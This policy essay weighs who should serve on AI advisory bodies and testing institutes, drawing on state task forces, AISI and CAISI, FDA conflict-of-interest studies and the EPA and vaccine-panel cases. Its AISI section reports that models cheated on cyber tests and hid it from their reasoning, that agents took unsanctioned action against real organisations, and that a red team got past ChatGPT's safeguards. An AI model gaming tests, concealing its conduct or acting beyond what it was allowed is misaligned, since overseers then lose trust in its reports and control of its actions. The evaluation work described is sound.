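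They have to advise on placing independent reviewers inside frontier AI companies and on requiring a "kill switch" for models that get out of control. They will also consider whether the state's definition of a serious safety incident should cover loss of control. The questions about reviewers and definitions largely concern law and institutions, which suits this group well. Whether a kill switch would work is partly an engineering question, because a model may run on many machines, and an agent may have copied files or started other programs before anyone tries to stop it. The governor's order calls for "national experts", according to *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight*, so the state could still consult someone who has contained such a system.

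Goldman is probably not a builder in the relevant sense, since he held his product jobs long before frontier language models existed. That experience could help him judge whether a company would use a kill switch that drove away customers, but it wouldn't have taught him how to design one.

Chief executives are harder to classify. Most know how much their company spends on safety, why it delayed a release and which risks worry its staff. This information is valuable and rarely public, but it differs from knowing how training changed a model's behaviour. Dario Amodei, who also sat on the 2024 board, clearly counts as a builder because he led research on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI before he ran Anthropic. Among the first 13 members of the science council, Sergey Brin may have the best claim to be a builder, since he came out of retirement in 2023 to lead Google's response to its AI rivals. Huang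 and Su run companies that make the chips others use to train models. They could advise well on computing power, but less well on whether a model hides its reasoning from testers.

An appointer could settle most cases by asking what the candidate personally did on a particular system, and when. The date matters because methods change quickly. Someone who last trained a model in 2020 may know less about current agents than a junior engineer does.

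### Seats reserved in state task forces

State legislatures have been more willing to specify who gets a seat. Kansas Health Institute (2026) tabulated 16 measures from 12 states and Guam. New Jersey and Mississippi each have a pair of near-identical bills, so the table covers 14 distinct bodies. Counting only voting seats for people who aren't legislators or state officials, they divide like this:

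| Guaranteed seats | Bodies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AI and at least one affected field | Hawaii, Illinois, Maryland, Texas, West Virginia | 5 |
| AI only | Kentucky, New Jersey's advisory council | 2 |
| Neither | Alaska, Connecticut, Guam, Mississippi, Missouri, New Jersey's funding task force, Virginia | 7 |

Seven of the 14 measures guarantee a seat to someone with an AI background, and five guarantee one to a domain expert. Seven is a generous count, because Hawaii's bill would accept an "interest" in AI development in place of experience, and New Jersey's council would accept expertise in the "use or design" of AI, which could include someone who only uses it. No measure requires experience with frontier systems.

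Some panels in the bottom row nearly qualify for a higher one. New Jersey's funding task force and Virginia's commission mention AI expertise only as one of several options, as S. 4046 does. Mississippi's task force may add nonvoting advisers from health care, education and AI businesses. The institute's table omits the qualifications Guam sets for two private-sector members, so Guam might belong in a higher row. Alaska's task force would have consisted only of seven legislators.

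Maryland has one of the most precise requirements for a domain expert. At least one of its health care members must have clinical experience, so a hospital lobbyist without it couldn't be the only health care member. A failed Texas bill had perhaps the neatest design, with one seat each for experts on AI systems, ethics, police use of AI and constitutional rights. Of the four measures that the institute lists as enacted, only Maryland's and West Virginia's guarantee a vote to an outsider with an AI background.

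Most of these bodies study how state agencies, schools or employers use AI, so they need a frontier engineer less than a national panel does. Someone who has bought and run software for a school system might help them more.

California's SB 813 came closer to requiring expertise in AI safety. Its June 2026 version, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), created a seven-member commission to write standards for AI auditors. One seat was for an academic who has researched AI safety. Two were for businesses that develop or deploy AI, one with more than 100 workers and one with fewer. Civil society, workers, the state accountancy board and the attorney general had one each. The commission would do more than advise, but other legislatures could copy the way it specifies who fills each seat. This method doesn't guarantee technical expertise, though,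 because either business could send a lawyer.

### A proposal for a commission that reports in six months

In October 2026 Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the Secretary of Commerce, proposed in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that Congress create an AI commission and give it six months to make an initial report (Baird, 2026). The commission would include congressional leaders from the technology, commerce and national security committees, former officials, public interest and private sector representatives, and "independent domain experts". The private sector members would include both AI developers and others.

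Baird would have the commission answer four questions:

- what the federal government should do about AI, and what capabilities it needs
- what developers and users of AI systems must do, and how to enforce it
- how developers, agencies and allies should share information about risks
- which international agreements are most urgent, including with China

Baird's precedents concern national security. After the September 2001 attacks, a task force convened by the Markle Foundation, which she then led, took six months to design a way for intelligence agencies to share information. Agencies began to adopt its ideas while the official 9/11 Commission was still at work. The task force's work shows that outsiders can move fast, but the agencies' problem was partly one of organisation, which former officials understood well. An AI commission would also have to judge systems that may change before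 it reports.

Baird's strongest reason for acting quickly is that the engineers, researchers and executives who understand AI best are raising the alarm. Yet the proposed list of members has no seat for an independent engineer or evaluator. Developers would represent their industry, and domain experts might know medicine or war but not AI models. That may be enough for most of the four questions, since they concern law, agencies and diplomacy. But the question about sharing information would benefit from someone who has investigated an AI incident and knows which records a company keeps and which it deletes after a week.

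### The case for and against stricter criteria

The main reason to put stricter criteria in law is that little else constrains the choice. Courts defer to agencies on whether a panel is balanced, a congressional commission may be exempt from the balance rule, and an appointer who prefers famous people can call them recognised experts. If a law reserves a seat for someone who has tested frontier systems, outsiders can check whether any member has done so and object if none has.

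Criteria can also become outdated. If a 2021 law had required experience in training large models, it might have excluded people who test AI agents, a job that hardly existed then. Congress would have to amend such a law each time the field changed, whereas a secretary of commerce can adjust with the next appointment. Strict rules on expertise can also conflict with strict rules on financial interests. A bill that requires current experience at the frontier and bans every financial interest in AI may leave only a handful of candidates, many of whom won't want the job.

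Another objection is that a commission recommending laws needs members who can persuade Congress to pass them, and a famous chief executive or a former senator may do that better than an excellent engineer. This is a fair reason to give some seats to well-known people, but with six outsiders there is room for engineers too.

Reserved seats work most easily when one person fills them all, as the governor would have done for the four Texas experts. S. 4046 has four appointers, so if it only required one of the six outsiders to be an AI technologist, each leader could leave that appointment to the others. Congress could avoid this by assigning each requirement to a particular leader. For example, one of the Senate majority leader's two outsiders could be someone who has trained or tested frontier systems, and one of the Speaker's could be a labour economist, with no set background for the other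 four. The ban on interests would also have to change, perhaps to a disclosure rule with written waivers. Otherwise the technologist's seat could go only to someone who had left the industry and sold their shares, or to an evaluator who had never owned any.

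## Government testing institutes: hiring people who have built frontier systems

A government that wants engineers' knowledge of AI can employ them instead of appointing them to a panel. Britain has done this since 2023 at what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The United States has a smaller body within the Commerce Department, known for most of 2026 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Staff at both test frontier systems themselves, sometimes before release, whereas most advisory panels read about tests run by others. Neither body can order a company to change a model.

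### Two budgets and a proposal for $100 million

| | AISI (Britain) | CAISI (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | £66m, about $88m | $10m, or $15m with a loan |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's |
| Technical pay | Mostly £65,000 to £145,000 | A draft bill would allow pay above the main federal scale |
| Share from frontier companies | Not published | Not published |

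The British figures come from AISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American allocation at $10m. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives $15m for the year because it includes part of a $10m government loan to CAISI, split over two years. The gap between British and American funding is likely to widen, since Britain announced an additional £120m for AISI in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

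Both bodies have hired from frontier companies. AISI says its technical staff include "senior alumni" of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but doesn't say how many. Some of its best-known recruits have left their posts. AISI now lists Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at both companies, as its former chief scientist. Jade Leung stepped back as chief technology officer in September 2026 and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She had led OpenAI's governance team, so her time there doesn't count as experience building frontier systems. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI.

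Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have drafted a bill that would authorise $100m a year for CAISI. It would also let CAISI pay critical technical experts above the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The House science committee has unanimously approved a separate bill with $20m for CAISI. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Obernolte offered an amendment to raise this to $100m, then withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Congress would still have to vote separately to provide any money it authorises.

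Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the committee that people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants CAISI to attract them for "tours of duty", short periods in government before they return to industry. The special pay powers might therefore matter as much as the extra money.

### Hiring by work test

AISI judges candidates quite differently from how the European Commission does. In its 2026 job advertisement *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, AISI asks for hands-on experience with AI models used in biology, strong machine-learning skills, and enough biology to tell whether a test makes scientific sense. It doesn't require a doctorate or publications. Applicants do a take-home exercise and then discuss it with one of the institute's specialists.

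Specialists who hire other specialists avoid much of the problem that Goldman's novice faces, because they can assess a candidate's work directly. An office with no specialists can't do this for its first few hires. A team of specialists may also keep choosing people who think as they do.

AISI sets pay for the post outside the civil service's usual framework for digital staff. At the top level, a technical allowance makes up nearly half of the £145,000 salary. Frontier companies still offer far more. The Indian Express's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that many staff turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars. People who make that choice are probably public-spirited, but they may also be more worried about AI than the average engineer.

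Security vetting narrows the field further. The biology post requires a clearance that usually takes about ten years of residence in Britain to get. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work, but an engineer who has spent a whole career in San Francisco would struggle to qualify for the biology post.

### A cyberattack test from question to finding

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two simulated computer networks that AISI built to test how far an AI agent could get through a long attack without human help. One represents a company's network and takes 32 steps to defeat. The other represents an industrial control system and takes seven. The institute tested seven AI models, released between August 2024 and February 2026.

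Designing such a network requires security specialists. They know which weaknesses real companies have, in what order an attacker would meet them, and what should count as completing a step. They also supply the time a skilled person would usually need, which is about 20 hours for the corporate attack. A minister could hardly tell whether 32 steps was a lot without that figure.

AI engineers then have to get the best performance out of each model, partly by giving it enough computing power. In AISI's tests, performance rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the computing budget *C*:

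steps completed ≈ a + b log₁₀(*C*)

Each tenfold increase in the budget therefore adds about the same number of steps, *b*. For example, a hypothetical model that completes 8 steps on a small budget and 12 with ten times as much should complete about 16 with a hundred times as much. Someone who tested only the small budget would report about half the steps the model could complete with the hundredfold budget. The results showed no plateau, so even the largest budget tested didn't establish an upper limit.

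Engineers also need to spot misleading test results. An agent can reach its goal by exploiting a fault in the test instead of completing the attack, which AISI calls cheating. AISI found that every model it checked for cheating had tried it. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and often left it out of their written reasoning. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. An engineer can find the suspicious runs in the logs, but it may take a security specialist to tell a cheat from an ingenious attack that would also work on a real network.

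In later tests, AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. That version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the industrial attack. The gap on the corporate attack could be due to chance. If two equally able models had nine successes in 20 attempts between them, they would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. There is firmer evidence that both models can sometimes complete an attack that would take a skilled person most of a working week in short shifts.

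Technical skill doesn't prevent every mistake. AISI disclosed that in July 2026 agents in one of its cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

### Biology tests and the human comparison group

Domain experts have an even larger role in biology, because answering questions about laboratory work is very different from doing it. AISI, a British government body, compares models' answers with those of PhD holders "or equivalent professionals", such as people with four or more years in biosecurity policy. It thus gives a figure for equivalence, which the European Commission left undefined, but uses it only to choose who takes a test.

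These experts scored 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry questions. Models first reached the expert baseline in 2024, and by December 2025 AISI reported that they exceeded it by up to 60%. The choice of experts affects that result, because a weak comparison group makes the models look stronger. Someone who has spent four years writing biosecurity policy may know little about growing cells, and a biologist would notice that sooner than an engineer would.

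Trials in real laboratories have produced mixed results. AISI's internal studies found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices, found that access to a model did not significantly increase the number who completed the whole sequence of tasks. Only 6.6% of those limited to the internet completed it. People with access to a model had somewhat higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks.

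On computer-based biology problems, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't using them to their full ability. An engineer could help novices use the models better, but a biologist would have to judge which of these experiments resembles the danger a government fears. Models have also improved a great deal since the laboratory trial in summer 2025, so its result can't establish what novices could do now.

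The American government has run a similar experiment. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with employees who had never done laboratory work. The team recorded whether participants completed each part and watched how they dealt with the AI system, the equipment and one another. Such observations can help explain why someone who has the correct answer from an AI system still fails to carry out the laboratory work.

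### The argument for including builders

These tests clearly need AI engineers. Whether those engineers should have worked at a frontier company is a separate matter, and the case for hiring them rests on four premises:

1. Companies have important knowledge about frontier systems that they don't publish.
2. People who worked there carry this knowledge with them and can use it.
3. The knowledge improves the government's assessment.
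4. The improvement is worth more than any bias they bring.

The argument fails if any one of them is false.

### What companies know and don't publish

Frontier companies keep a lot to themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos but withheld it from the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. Most outside researchers therefore could not check what it could do. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) also observe in *Trust but Verify*, a report on California's AI law, that frontier companies hold much of the technical expertise on managing the risks.

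However, a government can get some of this knowledge without hiring anyone from the companies, because testers with access to a model can see what it does even if they didn't help build it. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Mythos, and it released its findings six days after the announcement.

AISI's researchers learn much less about how the company made the model. The Indian Express reports that they receive no information about how the top models are trained, although AISI's website says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both may be true if companies describe their approach only in general terms. Someone who has trained a frontier model would be better at noticing which details are missing.

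### Confidentiality and the age of inside knowledge

An engineer who leaves an AI company for a government institute brings general skill and knowledge of the company's secrets. The engineer may know from experience that a model does badly when it has too little time to correct its mistakes, and may also know exactly what data the company used. English and American law generally let people use their skill in a new job but not disclose trade secrets, and a confidentiality agreement may restrict them further. Governments can therefore expect to gain mostly skill, which is less than the argument for hiring builders sometimes implies. That skill is still useful, because an engineer who can't reveal what a former employer does may be able to suggest a good question to ask another company.

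The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that companies currently grant access to models at their own discretion, one release at a time, and under non-disclosure agreements. A government tester may therefore have to keep secrets for both a former employer and the company whose model is being tested.

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly inside knowledge goes out of date, but AISI's comparisons of models offer a rough clue. In mid-2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. On AISI's narrower tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from that February. If others can catch up this quickly, a method that gave one company an advantage may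 be widely known within months. But they may have caught up by a different method, and the original could still be secret.

On that rough scale, a two-year stay in government is about three to six times as long as the gap between closed and open models. Some skills should stay useful much longer, such as checking whether a model saw the test questions during training. But an institute that wants current knowledge of training has to keep recruiting, and tours of duty would help it do so. They also send people back to industry with knowledge of how the government tests models, perhaps including its secret test questions.

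### Whether the knowledge improves an assessment

Some of the work at AISI closely resembles work at a frontier company. AISI's 2025 job advertisement *Research Scientist* describes a team that improves models' performance by adding tools, changing instructions and training them further before others assess them. An engineer who has done this for a company should be productive immediately.

People can also learn these skills elsewhere. Xander Davies, a computer scientist who leads an AISI red team, joined after studying at Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. His team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on what was then the newest ChatGPT. His case shows that someone who chose government over industry can lead a team that finds serious flaws, though one case can't show how much company experience helps. People who have built frontier systems probably add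 more when an institute needs to understand why a model behaves as it does, or whether a company's proposed fix is likely to work. They have no special advantage in estimating AI's effect on jobs or deciding what the law should require.

Better technical work also doesn't guarantee a better decision. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the American export-control order in June that led the company to take two models offline. Transformer reports that the evaluations had little influence on what happened, while senior officials and business leaders the president listens to had much more. Hiring another excellent engineer wouldn't have given the evaluations more influence.

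### Shares, loyalties and future jobs

Governments can deal with some conflicts of interest simply. Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. The company's value has risen from about $4 billion in early 2023 to perhaps $900 billion, so he gave up a large gain by selling. Other interests are harder to remove. A former employee may trust old colleagues too readily or hold a grudge, and anyone in the field may hope for a job at one of the companies.

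The hope of a future industry job also affects people who have never worked in industry. By the time *Trust but Verify* came out, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. A rule against hiring former company employees would not address this problem. A waiting period before testers could join a company would help, but it would make recruitment even harder.

British MPs have raised a similar concern about Matt Clifford, who chairs ARIA, a public research funding agency, and used to advise the prime minister on AI. Clifford accepted a senior role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest. She asked how the government would protect commercially valuable information and whether some conflicts were too serious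 to manage by stepping out of particular decisions. The same questions apply to a tester who leaves AISI for a company.

An institute can also become too friendly with companies even if it employs none of their former staff. As long as access to models is voluntary, a company can withhold its next model from an institute that embarrasses it. A legal right of access would reduce this pressure more than a stricter hiring rule would.

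Outside engineers could also check the government's tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, under a June 2026 executive order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for powerful cyber models and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres review the process. These centres have technical staff and secure buildings, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money.

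Political interference can do at least as much harm as industry ties. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Burns's successor resigned after a few months. In June the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, and officials later asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. The EU's Scientific Panel is better protected from political interference because its members may not take instructions and its secretariat must publish their opinions.

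### Flaws found by government testers

The best evidence that government testing is worthwhile is the flaws it has found. AISI has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, and companies have used its results to strengthen their systems. OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, but none from CAISI.

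This comparison doesn't show what builders contribute, because both institutes employ them. AISI's larger budget and staff could easily explain the difference. The companies also choose what to include, and CAISI may have reported flaws privately. The companies acknowledged these weaknesses, so they aren't examples of an institute showing that a company had overstated its model's safety. AISI keeps much of its research private, so such a disagreement might never become public.

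Parliament has not supplied the missing evidence on how good AISI's tests are. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that AISI took almost two months to respond to a meeting request and then offered a date when MPs would be away. That is a fair complaint about accountability, but it doesn't show whether AISI's tests are accurate. Onwurah's letter concerns conflicts and safety policy rather than the quality of particular assessments.

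No published study compares government assessments made with and without people who have built frontier systems. AISI could run one by giving several teams the same model and computing budget, and including a former frontier engineer on only some of them. Security specialists who didn't know which teams those were could then judge how much of the model's ability each team had uncovered and how many false results it had caught. The study would need more than two teams, since one unusually good tester could otherwise decide the outcome.

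## Drug, vaccine and environmental committees: what happens when experts with ties are admitted or barred

Nobody seems to have measured how ties to AI companies change the advice governments get. Drug regulation has much better records. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consults committees of outside experts on some medicines. An official reads out the members' financial interests before they discuss the product, and they often vote afterwards, so researchers can compare the votes of members with and without ties.

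The votes don't bind the FDA, but it usually acts in line with them. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021 and found that 88% of the agency's actions matched the committee's vote. Some of that agreement would have happened anyway, since the agency's staff and the committee look at much the same evidence.

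### How often drug advisers had ties, and how they voted

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Peter Lurie and colleagues, 2006) used the transcripts of 221 meetings that 16 FDA drug committees held from 2001 to 2004. Lurie worked at Public Citizen, a consumer group that often criticises the agency. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voter declared a financial tie to an affected company. If each voter is counted once for every meeting they attended, 28% had a tie, most often consulting work or investments. The FDA kept members away from a meeting because of a conflict in only about 1% of cases.

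The rate ranged from 10% on the committee for reproductive drugs to 51% on the one for anaesthetics. Seven of the 16 committees had rates of 20% or less, which Lurie and colleagues took as a sign that the FDA could find enough experts without ties if it tried hard.

They then studied 76 meetings that had a usable yes-or-no vote on a product. Excluding members with ties would not have changed any result, but it would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8. Some of this pattern comes from arithmetic rather than bias. If a committee votes 12 to 0 for a drug and three members have ties, excluding them leaves 9 to 0, a smaller margin even though everyone agreed.

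Comparing people within the same meeting is a fairer test. Voters with any tie were 10% more likely to support the drug than colleagues without one (95% confidence interval 3% to 17%). Those with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely to support it, even though a competitor would normally gain if the drug failed. Lurie and colleagues suggest that people with ties may be friendlier to industry in general. They had only 11 meetings for ties to the drug's own maker, too few to show an effect in either direction.

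One well-known vote did depend on members with ties. In 2005 a committee considered three COX-2 inhibitors, painkillers suspected of harming the heart. Members who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the members who had received fees, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. The meeting fell outside the period that Lurie and colleagues studied, so their finding that no result would have changed without such members doesn't cover it.

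### Ties to one company and ties to several

In a later study with far more data, *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. She distinguished people with ties only to the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review, from people with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors.

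Her results are odds ratios, which are the odds of a favourable vote among members with a given tie divided by the odds among members with none. The odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. To make the ratios easier to read, the last column shows what they would mean if 60% of members without ties voted for the sponsor.

| Member's ties | Odds ratio | p-value | Illustrative share voting for the sponsor |
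|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | | 60% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 69% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 88% |

Pham-Kanter concluded that members with ties only to the sponsor tend to favour it, while members with ties to several companies do not appear to. "Not all ties are alike," she told Relias Media, a medical publisher, warning that choosing experts by a simple count of their ties would exclude some good ones along with the bad.

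The evidence that the two groups differ is weaker than it looks. The study did not detect a lean among people with several ties (p = 0.48), but they may still have a small one. Even if both kinds of tie had the same effect, a gap as large as that between 1.49 and 1.16 would arise by chance more than a third of the time, according to a calculation from the published figures that treats the two estimates as independent.

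It is also unclear whether the money causes the favourable opinions. A company presumably invites people who already think well of its research onto its advisory board, so their opinion may have come before the money. If so, banning them from committees would still remove some favourable votes, but paying them less would not change their minds.

Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reported on another study, which found that conflicts of interest had little practical effect on the outcome of votes. This is compatible with Pham-Kanter's result, because a few members who lean towards a company can change the outcome only when the vote is close. Of the 76 votes that Lurie and colleagues studied, 34 were unanimous.

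Lurie's and Pham-Kanter's studies measured a lean towards companies in members' votes, but not whether those votes turned out to be right. The lean is a reason for suspicion, but a member who supports a drug that later proves safe and useful has given good advice, whoever paid them. The studies therefore can't show how much worse the advice became.

### An engineer with shares in one AI company

The engineer who left a frontier developer a year ago still holds €200,000 of its shares. If he sat on a panel judging whether that company's new model is safe to release, he would resemble the FDA members with ties only to the sponsor, and his colleagues would have some reason to expect him to favour the company. Pham-Kanter's figures give less reason to worry about someone who has done paid testing for three rival developers.

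This comparison calls for caution because her main result covers financial interests of all kinds, and the strongest effect came from advisory board ties rather than shareholdings. The engineer's holding may also be larger than those in the data. When Lurie and colleagues wrote, FDA rules automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000 invested in a company the meeting was likely to affect. The engineer may also hold a grudge against the company despite owning its shares.

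The effect of ties to several companies also depends on what the committee is deciding. FDA committees often vote on one company's product, so a member with ties to that company and its rivals has interests on both sides. AI panels more often consider rules for every developer. If a rule would cost all developers money, the engineer wouldn't become more neutral about it by buying shares in two of his old company's competitors, because he would then have three reasons to oppose it instead of one.

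### The Environmental Protection Agency bars its own grant holders

On 31 October 2017 Scott Pruitt, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred anyone holding one of its research grants from its advisory committees. The earlier ethics rules let grant holders serve if they stayed out of matters that would specially affect their own grants (summarised in Midpage, 2020). Pruitt said he wanted the "best independent scientific advice", according to *EPA Boards Add Industry and State Officials, Drop Scientists* (Reilly and Bogardus, 2017).

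The rule has some merit, since a scientist who depends on an agency's money may hesitate to criticise it. But it barred the people most likely to know the subject. Harvard Law School's *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020) explains that competition for the grants is fierce, so the winners tend to be leaders in their fields. The agency also directs the money towards newly recognised problems, so its grant holders become specialists in questions that few others have studied. The school's law clinic made these points in briefs against the directive, but they are hard to dispute.

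Academics' share of the EPA's Science Advisory Board fell by 27 percentage points, and their share of its Board of Scientific Counselors fell by 45, according to GAO figures reported by Gigafact, a fact-checking site. Inside Climate News' *Trump’s EPA Skipped Ethics Reviews for Several New Advisers, Government Watchdog Finds* gives a smaller fall for academics on the science committees, from 77% to 55% by March 2018. Their share stayed at about 82% over the same stretch of President Obama's first term, it reports, which suggests that a change of president doesn't normally have this effect. The number of members from regulated industries rose from three to five on the Science Advisory Board and from one to three on the Board of Scientific Counselors, according to the Daily Herald.

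The directive may not explain the whole change. Pruitt also ended the practice of giving members a second three-year term, which removed experienced people whether or not they had grants. GAO found that the agency had skipped a key step in its own procedure when it appointed 20 members of two committees.

At a 2019 House hearing reported by AIP, a physics organisation, Representative Ralph Norman defended the new policy, saying that a board with more than three-quarters of its members from one stakeholder group did not seem balanced to him. Thomas Burke, a witness, replied that scientific review depends on having the right disciplines represented, and that stakeholders have their say elsewhere. Burke has the better argument for a body that judges evidence. University scientists can disagree about almost everything, so working for universities does not make them a single interest group.

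The EPA won the first rulings. In February 2019 a federal judge in Washington dismissed a challenge because weighing candidates' relative qualifications was a matter for the agency, according to ELR's *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* (2019). A court in Massachusetts also ruled for the agency, according to a timeline by Harvard's environmental law programme (Harvard EELP). Appeals courts overturned both rulings in 2020. Judge David Tatel's opinion for the appeals court in Washington, which covered nearly two dozen EPA committees, held that federal committee rules gave judges a standard to apply and that the agency had not properly explained its change of policy (Tatel 2020).

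A New York court had also ruled against the directive, and the court cancelled the ban in April 2020. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and the EPA’s Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out* notes that the EPA didn't have to reopen any committee's membership. After the third defeat, the EPA returned to its old policy. The Washington court had objected mainly to the lack of reasons for the ban, so a ban with a better explanation might have survived.

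An AI panel could repeat the mistake by excluding every researcher who has received a government grant for AI safety, or free computing time from a developer. A developer has a commercial interest in the panel's findings and a grant-making agency usually doesn't, but both tend to support people who do relevant work. The EU's Scientific Panel avoids a blanket ban by asking applicants to declare research support.

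### Who counts as a vaccine expert

In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, removed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. The committee recommends who should get which vaccines, and many insurers must cover what it recommends. Kennedy had called its members a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas" (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026, *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes*). He announced the first replacements two days after the removals.

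The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy ruled that they were likely to win their claim that the new committee broke the fair-balance requirement of the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Murphy (2026) found in his *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that only six of the 15 members seemed to have meaningful experience with vaccines, even on the most generous reading.

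Murphy began with the committee's own charter, which calls for people who know immunisation practice and public health, have used vaccines in clinical practice or preventive medicine, have done vaccine research, or can assess whether vaccines are safe and effective. He then went through the members' records one by one. His treatment of four of them bears directly on what should qualify someone for an AI panel:

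| Member's record | Murphy's view |
|---|---|
| More than 120 peer-reviewed works, many years in transplant surgery | No evidence of expertise in vaccines |
| 115 peer-reviewed publications, research on tuberculosis and other infections | No evidence that the work related to vaccines |
| A professorship in operations management, two recent papers on vaccines | Relevant, but probably too little |
| Early research on mRNA technology in the 1980s and 1990s | Too long ago to be enough today |

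So a long list of peer-reviewed papers on another subject did not help, and work on an early version of a technology did not make someone an expert in its current form. By the same reasoning, neither a professor with a hundred papers on traffic forecasting nor an engineer who last trained a neural network in 1995 would qualify for a panel on frontier models.

Murphy treated the way Kennedy had chosen the members as further evidence that nobody had paid much attention to balance. Appointments had usually taken about two years, with a wide call for candidates, letters of recommendation, conflict-of-interest forms and a review by a steering committee. Kennedy's appointments took a few months at most, and the department published no notice asking for nominations.

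Retsef Levi, the operations professor, told The Defender that a judge isn't qualified to assess members' qualifications. The Defender is an outlet of Children's Health Defense, a group that campaigns against vaccine policy and has tried to join the case (tdefender 2026, *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*). Levi's objection is a version of Goldman's problem about novices and experts, and it has some merit, because deciding that research on tuberculosis has no bearing on vaccines takes some knowledge of medicine. But Murphy mostly compared short biographies with a written requirement, which takes much less expertise than judging a scientist's work. He acknowledged that fuller evidence might show that some members were better qualified, and said the government had offered little beyond the summaries on the committee's website.

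More broadly, the government's lawyers warned in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026) that the ruling was a template for "judicial credentialing" of advisory committees across the government. They argued that an appointment has no legal effect by itself, because the committee's recommendations don't take effect until the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention adopts them. They said the EPA case was different because it challenged a single written rule that barred a whole class of scientists. They also said that no court had settled how judges should test for fair balance. They have a point there, because Murphy didn't set out a general standard.

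Their complaint about the remedy is even stronger. Murphy suspended 13 of the 15 appointments, including four members he had not found unqualified, because he considered the whole process tainted. That left the committee with too few members to act. At the appeal hearing on 6 October, Chief Judge David Barron said it was "hard to know precisely what harm this relief was designed to address", as Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reports. The government did not appeal against Murphy's suspension of the new members' earlier votes.

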